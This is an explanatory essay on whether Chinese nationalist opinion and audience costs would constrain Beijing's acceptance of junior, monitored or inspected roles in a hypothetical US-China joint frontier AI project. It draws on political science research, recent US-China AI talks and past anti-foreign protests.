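# Nationalist public opinion as a constraint on Chinese leaders' cooperation with the United States

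## What would Beijing be asked to accept, and why might Chinese nationalists object?

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, and its leaders never face a competitive election, so voters cannot remove a leader who concedes too much to a foreign government. Chinese officials still tell foreign counterparts that public feeling limits what they can concede, and many scholars of Chinese foreign policy think there is some truth to this, at least on Japan, Taiwan and American pressure. This feeling is a nationalist conviction that stronger states once robbed and bullied China, and that a proper Chinese government does not yield to them again.

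People who describe nationalist opinion as a constraint on Chinese leaders often conflate three claims: that the public dislikes concessions, that it can punish leaders for making them, and that leaders change policy to avoid that punishment. The public might punish leaders by protesting or by giving their rivals grounds to attack them. Political scientists call the political damage from breaking a public commitment an audience cost. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to find than evidence for the last. A survey showing that most Chinese people resent a concession, for example, is weak evidence that anyone in the leadership worried about that resentment.

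A joint frontier AI project is a hard hypothetical case. China and the United States would work together under shared rules to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No such project exists, but if one did, much would depend on the terms Beijing had to accept.

### Junior, monitored, inspected

A junior partner has less voting power, a smaller share or later access than the leading partner. For example, Washington might hold 55 percent of the votes on the project's board and Beijing 20 percent, and Chinese ministries might receive each new model six months after American agencies.

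Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, made one such proposal in its 2025 paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work). Intelsat was the consortium that a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted according to their investment, and the American member, the company Comsat, started with about 61 percent and managed the system as well. The American share shrank as other countries invested. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in which every member had one vote. Its decision is an awkward precedent for proposals that would give a great power the smaller share.

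The United States would almost certainly not take a junior role itself, and in any case two partners cannot both be junior to each other. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China at all, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government broadcaster Voice of America.

Under a monitored role, others watch a country's chips, laboratories or staff continuously. For example, a meter on every large Chinese data centre might report computing use to a secretariat abroad. The terms can be equal, since American data centres could have the same meters. In the closest American precedent, Washington lets the International Atomic Energy Agency apply safeguards at civil nuclear sites but keeps it away from sites with direct national security significance. A similar exemption would be hard to draw for AI, because the same chips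 can run a chatbot and do military work on the same day.

An inspected role goes further by letting foreign personnel enter a country's sites to check compliance. For example, a team with American members might arrive at a data centre in Guizhou, in south-west China, on two days' notice to count chips and read the logs of training runs. The United States has accepted something comparable from an adversary on mutual terms. Under the New START nuclear treaty, Russian inspectors visited American bases during the 2010s and American inspectors visited Russian ones, with an annual limit of eighteen inspections on each side. Congress was warier about the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the US law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

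Current policy suggests that Washington would not tolerate Chinese inspectors in an American AI laboratory. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as rejecting "a globalist scheme of control" over the technology. If Washington proposed inspections in China alone, it would therefore be asking Beijing to accept something it refuses to accept itself, and Chinese critics would easily notice the unequal terms.

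### Humiliation, and who teaches it

Most Chinese critics have been taught the national humiliation narrative, the official and popular account of China's subjection to foreign powers from the Opium War to 1949. Britain defeated the Qing empire in 1842, took Hong Kong, forced open five ports and collected an indemnity. Other powers, including the United States, soon extracted treaties of their own. Chinese people call these the unequal treaties because they placed the obligations on China alone. Foreigners accused of crimes in China answered to their own consuls, a privilege known as extraterritoriality that Chinese subjects abroad did not have. China lost the right to set its own tariffs, and an Ulsterman, Robert Hart, headed its customs service for almost half a century. In 1901, after the Boxer uprising, the powers won the right to station troops in Beijing and along the route to the sea.

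The Party says the humiliation ended when the Communists took power. Britain and America had already given up extraterritoriality in 1943, in treaties with the Nationalist government, but the Party relies on the simpler account because its claim to rule rests partly on having made China a country that foreigners cannot push around.

The Party has changed how it teaches this history. Under Mao, schoolbooks put more emphasis on class struggle and revolutionary victory. In June 1989 the army crushed the pro-democracy protests in Beijing, and days later Deng Xiaoping, then the country's most powerful leader, told his commanders that the worst mistake of the previous decade had been in education, above all political education. The Party then began a patriotic education campaign and issued a formal outline for it in 1994. Schools revised their history teaching, and local governments turned battlefields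 and museums into sites for class visits. The political scientist Zheng Wang argued in *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012) that the leadership used the campaign to rebuild its legitimacy after communist ideology had lost its hold. The timing fits his argument, but it doesn't show how many pupils believed what they were taught or whether they would have been nationalists anyway. The effort continues, and a Patriotic Education Law took effect in January 2024.

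Chinese leaders use the same language of sovereignty and equality in their diplomacy. When Xi Jinping met Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, he listed mutual respect first among his principles for relations between major countries. He said this meant non-interference and respect for sovereignty, territorial integrity and each country's chosen system, according to the translation in Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics. Two months earlier, Xi and Trump had adopted "reciprocity" as one of three words for the basis of the relationship, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi soon explained what it meant. He said that the two countries are equal in sovereignty and that "neither side stands above the other", according to *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship* in the Party-owned Global Times.

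Allowing foreign inspectors onto Chinese soil would touch on all of these grievances. Inspectors would have a legal right to enter, and Chinese officials would have little or no right to refuse them. International inspectors usually have legal immunity too, so one who broke Chinese law might never face a Chinese court, which is uncomfortably close to extraterritoriality. Chinese people learn about extraterritoriality in school, so the comparison would be familiar. A critic could also quote the government's own words and ask how the arrangement fits Wang's definition of reciprocity, which would make the objection harder to censor as disloyal.

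A junior role fails Wang's definition outright, but monitoring or inspection that bound both countries in the same way might meet it. Nationalists would find it harder to call inspections a national humiliation if Chinese teams were also inspecting laboratories in California. Meters are also less visible than inspectors and harder to photograph.

Beijing might also refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Its security services would worry, as American ones would, that inspectors would steal designs or map targets. A Chinese refusal would therefore not by itself be evidence that nationalist opinion had constrained China's leaders.

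### What counts as a backlash

"Backlash" can mean anything from a bad week on social media to the fall of a leader. It helps to grade it:

1. **Online criticism.** Users attack the concession in posts and comments, on platforms that the state censors. This costs them fairly little, and it is evidence of dislike.
2. **Elite criticism.** Officials, military officers or Party figures object, in print or behind closed doors. They belong to the elite audience, the people who could weaken or remove a leader, as distinct from the mass audience of the general public.
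3. **Street protest.** People gather outside an embassy, a company or a government office. They risk arrest unless the authorities have decided to let them march, so a protest can reveal strong feeling, official permission or both.
4. **A reversed policy or a weakened leader.** The government withdraws from the agreement or rewrites it, or the leader responsible loses allies, authority or office.

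The grades need not occur in order. A few generals could block an agreement without any street protests, and a huge wave of online anger could fade within two weeks without lasting effect. Only the last grade shows that someone suffered consequences or that policy changed, and even then one has to rule out other causes. If Beijing walked out of an AI agreement a week after new American chip controls, public anger would be only one possible cause.

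### What the two governments have agreed so far

Official talks on AI began under President Biden. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Later that year, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026).

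Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first talks took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave AI a single sentence at the end. Expectations had been low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had predicted that the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

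Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first written commitments. The Chinese release, carried in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet lists the same three items, but the two documents visibly differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese release kept to "artificial intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) quoted the foreign ministry as saying it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that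 it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

Wang Yi's briefing after the visit went a little beyond the release. By Wang's account, the presidents had said that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". That may have been an opening for joint work, but if so, the White House did not take it up. Kratsios said the same week that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

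In a speech on 10 November about what Washington wanted from the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

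China published an account of that meeting the same day. In it Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report carried by Global Times (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, but gave no details. The White House had issued no readout when Sinocism and CNA published their analyses of the meeting, so the American account has to come from what Trump and Bessent said, and their remarks are hard to reconcile. Trump told the leaders assembled in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November, back at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to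 the American public radio report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026).

Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chinese nationalists have little to object to because nobody has published the terms.

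As far as the public record shows, the two governments are not negotiating a joint development project, and neither has proposed one. The experts VOA interviewed after the September summit did not expect the two sides even to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* is somewhat more optimistic, but it still foresees only technical channels for evaluating models, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures, over at least one to two years.

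The incident channel is the most concrete item so far, and it gives Chinese nationalists little to object to. Triolo expects each government to first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments to then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chinese officials would decide what to send, and no foreigner would monitor or enter a Chinese laboratory.

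## How can public opinion punish a leader who faces no election?

Political scientists first worked out how a domestic audience can constrain a leader by studying military crises, and most start from the model in Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. The model treats a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out and hopes that the other gives up first. At every moment, each leader can attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

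### Why a public threat binds a leader

For example, suppose a leader would lose 10 units of whatever he values by fighting a war over an island, but only 4 by quietly giving it up. He would rather give it up. Then he promises on television to fight for it, and he would lose another 8 by breaking that promise. He would now lose 12 by backing down and still only 10 by fighting, so he will fight unless the other side yields.

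In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, a critique of the theory, Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain two ways leaders can exploit this. A public threat signals resolve, because a leader who did not intend to fight would be reluctant to risk being punished for bluffing. A threat can also commit a leader who would otherwise have backed down, like the one in the example. If both leaders commit themselves before either learns how committed the other is, they can end up in a war over something that neither thought was worth one.

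In Fearon's model, once a crisis has begun, who backs down depends on which leader would be punished more at home for retreating. The publicly known balance of military power has no direct effect, because both leaders took it into account before the crisis began. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face the greater punishment, and he concluded that democracies could signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. But he didn't think voters were the only possible audience, and he listed kings, rival ministers and politburos as historical examples of others.

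When Chinese officials say that public opinion limits what they can concede, Washington has to judge whether to believe them. The claim is probably a bargaining tactic if autocrats face little punishment at home for backing down, but it might be true if the punishment is severe.

### Elites who can remove an autocrat

In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) made the best-known argument that many autocrats face audience costs, meaning domestic punishment for making a threat and then backing down. She argued that most autocrats depend on people who could remove them. She set three conditions for an audience cost, none of which requires an election or a free press. Some domestic group must have the means and the incentive to punish the leader. The group must think that making a threat and retreating is worse than conceding without a threat. Foreigners must also be able to see that punishment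 is possible.

The first condition is usually the hardest to meet, because punishing a leader takes coordination. Weeks compared the problem to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A minister who wants the leader gone will join a plot if he expects enough others to join, but he may go to prison if he is wrong about them. So ministers hide what they think, a form of preference falsification, and a leader can stay in office for years even when most of his colleagues want to remove him.

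Whether top officials can coordinate against a leader depends heavily on who controls the secret police and senior appointments. The Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after the plotters had secured majorities in the top Party bodies and the cooperation of the KGB, the security service. Khrushchev did not personally control the KGB, so it neither warned him nor arrested the plotters. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts afterwards, so they had risked less by turning on him. His opponents resented his farm policy and constant reorganisations of the Party as well as his retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so his fall is only partial evidence that a leader can be punished for a foreign policy failure.

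A personalist ruler, by contrast, runs the security services himself and fills high office with relatives and dependants. Plotting against him is dangerous for his officials, and they would probably lose their jobs if he fell. Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of his Politburo. Foreign governments could see from this that nobody could punish him.

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks sorted authoritarian regimes into four types by whether elites can hold the leader to account and whether those elites are mainly civilians or military officers. Accountable civilian regimes are "machines" and accountable military ones are "juntas". Their personalist counterparts are led by civilian "bosses" and military "strongmen", who can survive foreign policy disasters that would bring down the leader of a machine. China's ruling party has its own rules and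 hierarchy, which makes the regime look like a machine, although some scholars think Xi Jinping has weakened the elites who could check him.

Weeks tested the 2008 argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She couldn't observe audience costs directly, so she looked at how often the target of a threat or a use of force responded with military action of its own. If the target tends not to, it presumably believes that the challenger is serious. After she controlled for relative power, alliances and the issue at stake, the estimated probabilities of a military response were:

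- about 27 percent when the challenger was a stable democracy or a single-party state;
- about 37 percent for military regimes;
- about 44 percent for new democracies;
- about 48 percent for personalist regimes.

The results held when she left out countries with many disputes, including China. They suggest that adversaries take single-party states about as seriously as they take democracies. They are much weaker evidence about the reason, since the same pattern could appear even if no leader were ever punished. For example, personalist rulers might start more fights that they care little about, and their adversaries might have noticed.

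### How the general public comes in

Weeks's argument does not require ordinary citizens to care about foreign policy. If elites alone punished leaders, nationalist opinion would matter only where elites shared it. The wider public could also matter in at least three ways.

Public opinion can punish a leader most directly through protest. A crowd that gathers to denounce a foreign country can turn on its own government for being weak, and the police may find it risky to disperse people shouting patriotic slogans. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that this danger makes it harder for a government to offer concessions, and that a government that tolerates protests can show foreigners that it is constrained.

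China's most famous example is from 1919, when students in Beijing learned that the Paris peace conference would hand Germany's former rights in Shandong province to Japan. They marched on 4 May and burned the house of a minister they blamed. Merchants and workers in Shanghai went on strike in June. The government dismissed three officials the protesters had called traitors, and the Chinese delegation in Paris refused to sign the treaty. This was a policy reversal, the highest grade of backlash. But the government of 1919 barely controlled the country, whereas the Communist Party has far more police and far better surveillance.

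Protests might also weaken a government's legitimacy, the belief that it has a right to rule, even if they don't change its policy. Citizens who have lost that belief may obey less willingly and join the next protest more readily, even if they don't rebel, and the state may have to spend more on policing them. The Party is vulnerable to this because it claims to have ended China's subjection to foreigners. However, it is very hard to measure how much legitimacy the Party would lose by making a single concession, and easy to exaggerate the loss.

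Finally, rivals can use public anger against the leader. An official who wants to replace him needs to know who else does, and needs a charge that others can safely repeat. Nationalist protests can help with the coordination problem in the stag hunt by showing members of the elite that the leader is vulnerable. They can also supply the charge that he is soft on foreigners, which is safe to repeat because it sounds patriotic. When Party elders forced out the general secretary, Hu Yaobang, in January 1987, one of the complaints against him was that he had invited 3,000 young Japanese to China without proper consultation. The main charge was that he had been lenient towards liberal intellectuals and student protesters. His friendliness to Japan may have made the case against him easier to build, but he would probably have fallen anyway.

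Elites are probably more dangerous to most autocrats than the public is. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) cites work by the political scientist Milan Svolik suggesting that how long autocratic regimes last may depend mainly on leaders' vulnerability to their inner circle. Svolik later found, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed roughly a tenth. These figures cover removals for every reason, most of which had nothing to do with yielding to a foreign power.

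### How the costs differ

Democratic and authoritarian leaders can both pay for unpopular foreign policy, but they pay different people in different ways.

| | Democratic leader | Authoritarian leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Who punishes** | Voters, opposition parties, the leader's own party | Senior officials, military officers and security chiefs; less often, crowds |
| **By what means** | Poor polls, defeats in parliament, a lost election | Lost allies and authority, forced retirement, a coup; sometimes protest |
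| **How often** | Often, usually in small amounts | Rarely |
| **How severely** | Loss of office at worst, in most cases | Anything from a quiet pension to prison, exile or death |
| **How visibly to foreigners** | Very: polls, debates and election dates are public | Poorly: foreigners see purges and protests but little of the bargaining behind them |
| **How far the leader controls what the audience learns** | Not far, if the press is free and the opposition strong | Very far with the general public, much less with the elite |

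The severity of punishment varies widely among autocrats. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* (Ashworth and Ramsay 2022) describes sanctions for failure in a crisis ranging from loss of office to death. After losing power, Khrushchev received a pension and a house outside Moscow from his colleagues, and Hu Yaobang kept a seat on the Politburo, but neither had any guarantee of such treatment beforehand.

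Control of information matters because citizens can't punish a leader for something they don't know about. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) modelled how citizens learn whether a policy was good. An independent press can tell them enough to make their threat to punish a leader credible. If they hear only from the government and its political opponents, who both have reasons to mislead them, they are unlikely to learn enough to do this, whether they live in a democracy or an autocracy.

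In a study of military disputes over 35 years, Potter and Baum found that even democratic voters need widespread access to media and a robust opposition before they hear of foreign policy blunders. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs from how states behave in repeated disputes. They found that these costs depend not only on regime type but also on press freedom, the rules for appointing or removing the executive, and any history of rivalry with the other country. China has no free press but has long rivalries with Japan and the United States, so these findings have mixed implications for the audience costs its leaders face.

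Weeks's answer to the information problem is that insiders don't depend on the press, since a Politburo member will usually know that the leader made a threat and dropped it. Chinese censors could probably keep the voting shares in a joint AI project out of the headlines for a while, but the ministers and generals who had to carry out the agreement would still know them.

### Rare, ruinous punishment

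An invented example shows how two very different political systems can impose the same average cost. A democratic leader who makes an unpopular concession has a 0.9 chance of losing 2 units, perhaps a few points in the polls and some seats in the legislature. An authoritarian leader who makes the same concession has a 0.02 chance of losing 90 units, because he might lose his office and his freedom. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected cost:

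- Democratic leader: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8
- Authoritarian leader: 0.02 × 90 = 1.8

These risks have the same average loss, but most people give extra weight to ruin. Suppose each leader weighs a loss by its square, so that a loss ten times as large feels a hundred times as bad. The democrat's weighted loss is then 0.9 × 2² = 3.6, and the autocrat's is 0.02 × 90² = 162, which is 45 times as much. Squaring is arbitrary, but any rule that gives extra weight to large losses will make the autocrat more worried than the average loss alone would.

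A cautious autocrat would therefore try to reduce even a risk that looks small. He might keep the terms secret, start with a pilot he can cancel, or let a minister sign the agreement and take the blame. He might also involve the generals early so that they can't later claim to have opposed it. If such measures cut the probability from 0.02 to 0.005, the expected loss falls from 1.8 to 0.45, and he may well go ahead. Nationalist opinion would then have changed how he conceded without stopping him.

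Caution can also lead a leader to concede, because refusing may bring a lost war or an economic slump that his rivals can use against him. If refusal carries a 0.03 chance of the same loss of 90, its expected loss is 2.7, and the cautious leader should concede. Anyone who argues that Chinese leaders can't concede because they fear for their position has to explain why they would fear conceding more than refusing.

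Outsiders would struggle to detect this risk. If each concession carries an independent 2 percent chance of punishment, there is about a 67 percent chance that twenty concessions will pass without any leader being punished (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If the chance is only 0.2 percent, that figure rises to 96 percent. The expected harm to leaders is ten times greater in the first case, but twenty unpunished concessions would look the same in both. An American negotiator who has watched China make twenty concessions without incident therefore can't tell whether the danger his Chinese counterpart describes is real.

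Citizens and officials who hide their views from foreigners also hide them from their own leaders, so a Chinese leader may be guessing at the probability that public opinion will punish him. If he guesses 0.04 when the true probability is 0.02, he will behave as though public opinion were twice as dangerous as it is.

### Breaking one's word and giving way

Fearon separated the loss from conceding the issue at stake, which is the same whether a leader concedes at once or after a month of threats, from the additional losses that build up during the crisis. Audience costs are among the additional losses, though people often use the term more loosely for any public anger at a weak foreign policy. The domestic part of the loss from conceding is a concession cost, which a leader incurs by yielding to a foreign state, whether or not the leader had promised not to yield. In the island example, the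 concession cost is 4 and the audience cost is 8.

Survey researchers have found it difficult to isolate how much the public disapproves of a leader for breaking his word. In the standard experiment, which the political scientist Michael Tomz ran on Americans in a 2007 study, some respondents read that a president stayed out of a foreign conflict, while others read that he threatened to intervene and then backed down. The second president drew more disapproval, and Tomz treated the difference as the audience cost. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) found a similar reaction among Chinese respondents.

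Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that people might dislike a president who backs down both for breaking his word, which produces an inconsistency cost, and for threatening force in the first place, which produces what they call a belligerence cost. A pacifist would object to the threat even if the president had carried it out. After separating the two reactions, Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) adds another possible explanation, that a leader whose threat fails may look incompetent.

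Neither an inconsistency cost nor a belligerence cost is a concession cost, but the same approach would work for a joint AI project. A researcher could tell one group of Chinese respondents that Beijing had accepted an equal role, and a second group that it had accepted a junior role without ever having promised to refuse one. A third group would read that it had accepted the junior role after vowing never to depend on foreigners for AI. Suppose that 30, 50 and 60 percent disapproved. The concession cost would then be 20 percentage points and the audience cost another 10. (These figures are also invented.)

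If Beijing accepted a junior role without having vowed to refuse it, the public would still punish it for conceding, but not for breaking its word. Snyder and Borghard quote the strategist Thomas Schelling on the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Schelling argued that someone who is publicly invited to play and declines has already played. A Chinese leader could be in that position if an American president offered him 20 percent of the votes on live television. Accepting could look like submission even if he had made no threats and broken no promises.

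In principle, breaking an earlier vow of self-reliance would add an audience cost. Most research on audience costs covers leaders who threaten to act and then do nothing, whereas this vow is a promise not to do something. Levy and colleagues (2015) argue in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* that if people value consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of something and then gets involved.

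How much an earlier public statement would add to a backlash against a joint AI project depends on its wording. Xi called for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, but that does not amount to a promise to reject foreign partners. Officials could say that China was still building its own chips and models alongside the joint project. Wang Yi's definition of reciprocity would be harder to reconcile with a smaller vote for China. A vow that no foreigner would ever hold a veto over Chinese AI would be more awkward still, and Beijing would be wise to avoid one if it hoped to negotiate.

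### Are these costs real?

Some political scientists think that audience costs in the narrow sense hardly exist outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states, cases for which public opinion data are often available. They found very few in which fear of punishment for an empty threat seemed to affect what happened. They found none in which a public that had opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

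Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders rarely make threats that bind them, and prefer phrases like "grave consequences" that leave them a way out. Leaders who do retreat can say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter jets there, and few people would have wanted it to follow through anyway. Snyder and Borghard also think that the public cares much more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. And they doubt that authoritarian governments threatened by democracies consider audience costs at all.

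When a public punishes a leader for backing down, it has usually wanted a hard line from the start. In 1898, during a confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, the British public and some members of the cabinet were already furious with the French when the government published its uncompromising diplomatic letters. Observers thought the government had trapped itself by publishing them, but the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, would have faced anger from the public and his cabinet for conceding even if he had published nothing.

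This damages Fearon's theory much more than it damages the idea that nationalism constrains Beijing. Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that people care about national honour whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat, and that feeling is the source of a concession cost. Their evidence comes largely from democracies, so it doesn't establish that the Chinese public could punish a leader. But it does suggest that how badly Chinese nationalists want to refuse a junior role matters more than anything Xi had promised them beforehand.

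The statistical evidence also has problems. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data sets that scholars had used to show that democratic threats work better, and found few successful democratic threats in them. In many of the recorded disputes, the challenger never made a demand that it could have backed down from, so the target's reaction can't reveal much about audience costs, in democracies or in single-party states. Weeks used one of these data sets, on militarized disputes, so her result has part of the same problem.

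Defenders of the theory reply that researchers are looking for punishments that sensible leaders avoid. A leader who foresees severe punishment won't make the threat or the concession, so no punishment appears in the record. Suppose a government considers 100 concessions, 10 of which would bring punishment. It foresees nine of the ten and, because of public opinion, doesn't make them. Historians then observe 91 concessions and one punishment, a rate of about 1 percent, although 10 percent of the original 100 would have brought punishment.

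Snyder and Borghard think this reply goes too far. Leaders sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and researchers can check what happened to those leaders. A punishment that leaders always avoid would also be useless for signalling, because a threat impresses an adversary only if the leader takes a risk by making it.

Their second point is weaker for concessions than for threats, since public opinion can stop a leader from conceding even if it sends no signal to a foreign government. The reply also fits autocracies better than democracies, because an autocrat has more reason to avoid a punishment that might end in prison. But the reply can be used to excuse a lack of evidence. A government might have refused those nine concessions because they were bad for the country, and a historian who counts every refusal as proof of public pressure will overstate how often it mattered.

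Better evidence would come from cases in which a deal's terms stay the same but become more or less public. If a leader accepts a provision in a secret annex and rejects it after it leaks, national interest is a poor explanation, because the leak did not make the provision any worse for the country. Records of private meetings in which leaders discuss the domestic reaction would also help, but Chinese archives for recent decades are mostly closed, and officials have good reason to exaggerate their domestic troubles when they talk to Americans.

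## When has Beijing allowed anti-foreign protest, and when has it stopped it?

Outsiders can see whether the police let a crowd gather outside a foreign embassy, but not how the Politburo weighs public anger. Large crowds marched against Japan in 1985, 2005, 2010 and 2012, and against the United States in 1999. The authorities prevented protests against Japan in 1990 and 1996, and against the United States in 2001. They have never allowed mass street protests over Taiwan, the issue that matters most to Chinese nationalists.

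The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has the best-developed explanation of this pattern. In her doctoral dissertation, *Powerful patriots* (2008), she drew on more than 100 interviews to argue that Chinese leaders can use protest as a bargaining tactic, and that the tactic works because protest is dangerous. She developed the argument in a 2013 article on authoritarian signalling and a 2014 book of the same title as the dissertation.

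### How a dangerous crowd can be useful

Weiss's argument starts with the risk that a protest against foreigners will turn against the Chinese government. When a few hundred people march unharmed, others conclude that marching is safe and join them. Activists meet and learn to organise, and people with different grievances see a chance to air them. According to Weiss, the students who protested against Japan in 1985 built networks that later helped the democracy protests of 1986 and 1989. The official rallies of the Mao era carried no comparable risk because the Party chose who attended, so foreigners couldn't have learned much from them about the Party's resolve.

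Breaking up a protest also gets harder as the crowd grows. The night before a march, the police can visit a handful of organisers. A day later, they may need thousands of officers to remove, in front of cameras, people who now think they have a right to be there.

Foreigners who see Beijing allow a march can therefore infer that it cares strongly about the dispute. Suppose a march over a disputed island has a 2 percent chance of starting an uprising that would do the government 100 units of harm, an expected loss of 2. Suppose the march also makes the foreign government 30 percentage points more likely to yield. If Beijing values the island at 10, its expected gain is 3, which exceeds the expected loss, so it allows the march. If it values the island at only 4, its expected gain is 1.2, so it sends the police to stop the march.

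The crowd also makes it harder for the government to back down, much as a public threat does. The government would now also have to disperse angry protesters if it gave up the island, so it may refuse a concession it would otherwise have made.

A government that keeps angry students on campus looks unpatriotic to its own people. ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of the 2014 book, describes preventing a march, unlike allowing one, as a credible signal of reassurance, because the government has given up some of its domestic standing to keep a compromise possible.

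Both signals work only if the foreign government believes the protest is dangerous, which it won't if officials are visibly directing the protesters. The foreign government must also prefer China's current leaders to whoever might replace them, or it would have no reason to help them by making a concession.

Two simpler accounts are that the state stages the protests and that the state can't stop them. They predict different things:

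| | The state stages protests | The state can't stop protests | Weiss's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal public anger, but Beijing wants a standoff in one crisis and a deal in the other** | Protest whenever it is useful at home | Protest both times | Protest in the standoff, prevention before the deal |
| **Discontent at home is rising** | More protest, as a distraction | More protest, as control slips | Less permission, because the risk is greater |
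| **The two governments have settled** | Protest can continue if it still distracts people | Protest continues until anger fades | Permission ends |

The most useful test is to compare two crises that angered the public about equally but occurred when Beijing wanted different things from the foreign government.

### The bombed embassy and the spy plane

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. According to Weiss, the Chinese government saw the attack as a deliberate test of its resolve, while it was also in bitter negotiations over joining the World Trade Organization (WTO).

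Students marched on American missions across China. A crowd nearly overran the embassy in Beijing on the first night, and protesters in Chengdu set fire to the consul general's residence. On the second day the authorities bused students to the embassy and set the march routes. Beijing suspended military contacts and human rights talks with Washington. Chinese television broadcast President Clinton's apology on 11 May, and the marches soon ended. The United States later paid compensation for the dead and injured and for the building. The two countries agreed on terms for China's WTO entry that November.

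On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Students again wanted to demonstrate, but the authorities told them to stay on campus and told the media to tone down their coverage. Police quickly led away those who tried to protest. Beijing released the crew after the United States sent a letter that said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, but did not accept blame for the collision.

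In *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Weiss (2013) argues that Beijing restrained protests over the collision to protect its fragile relationship with George W. Bush, who had just taken office. John Keefe, an aide to the US ambassador, later recalled that Chinese officials had forbidden student demonstrations and had repeatedly said that the collision should not become a major affair.

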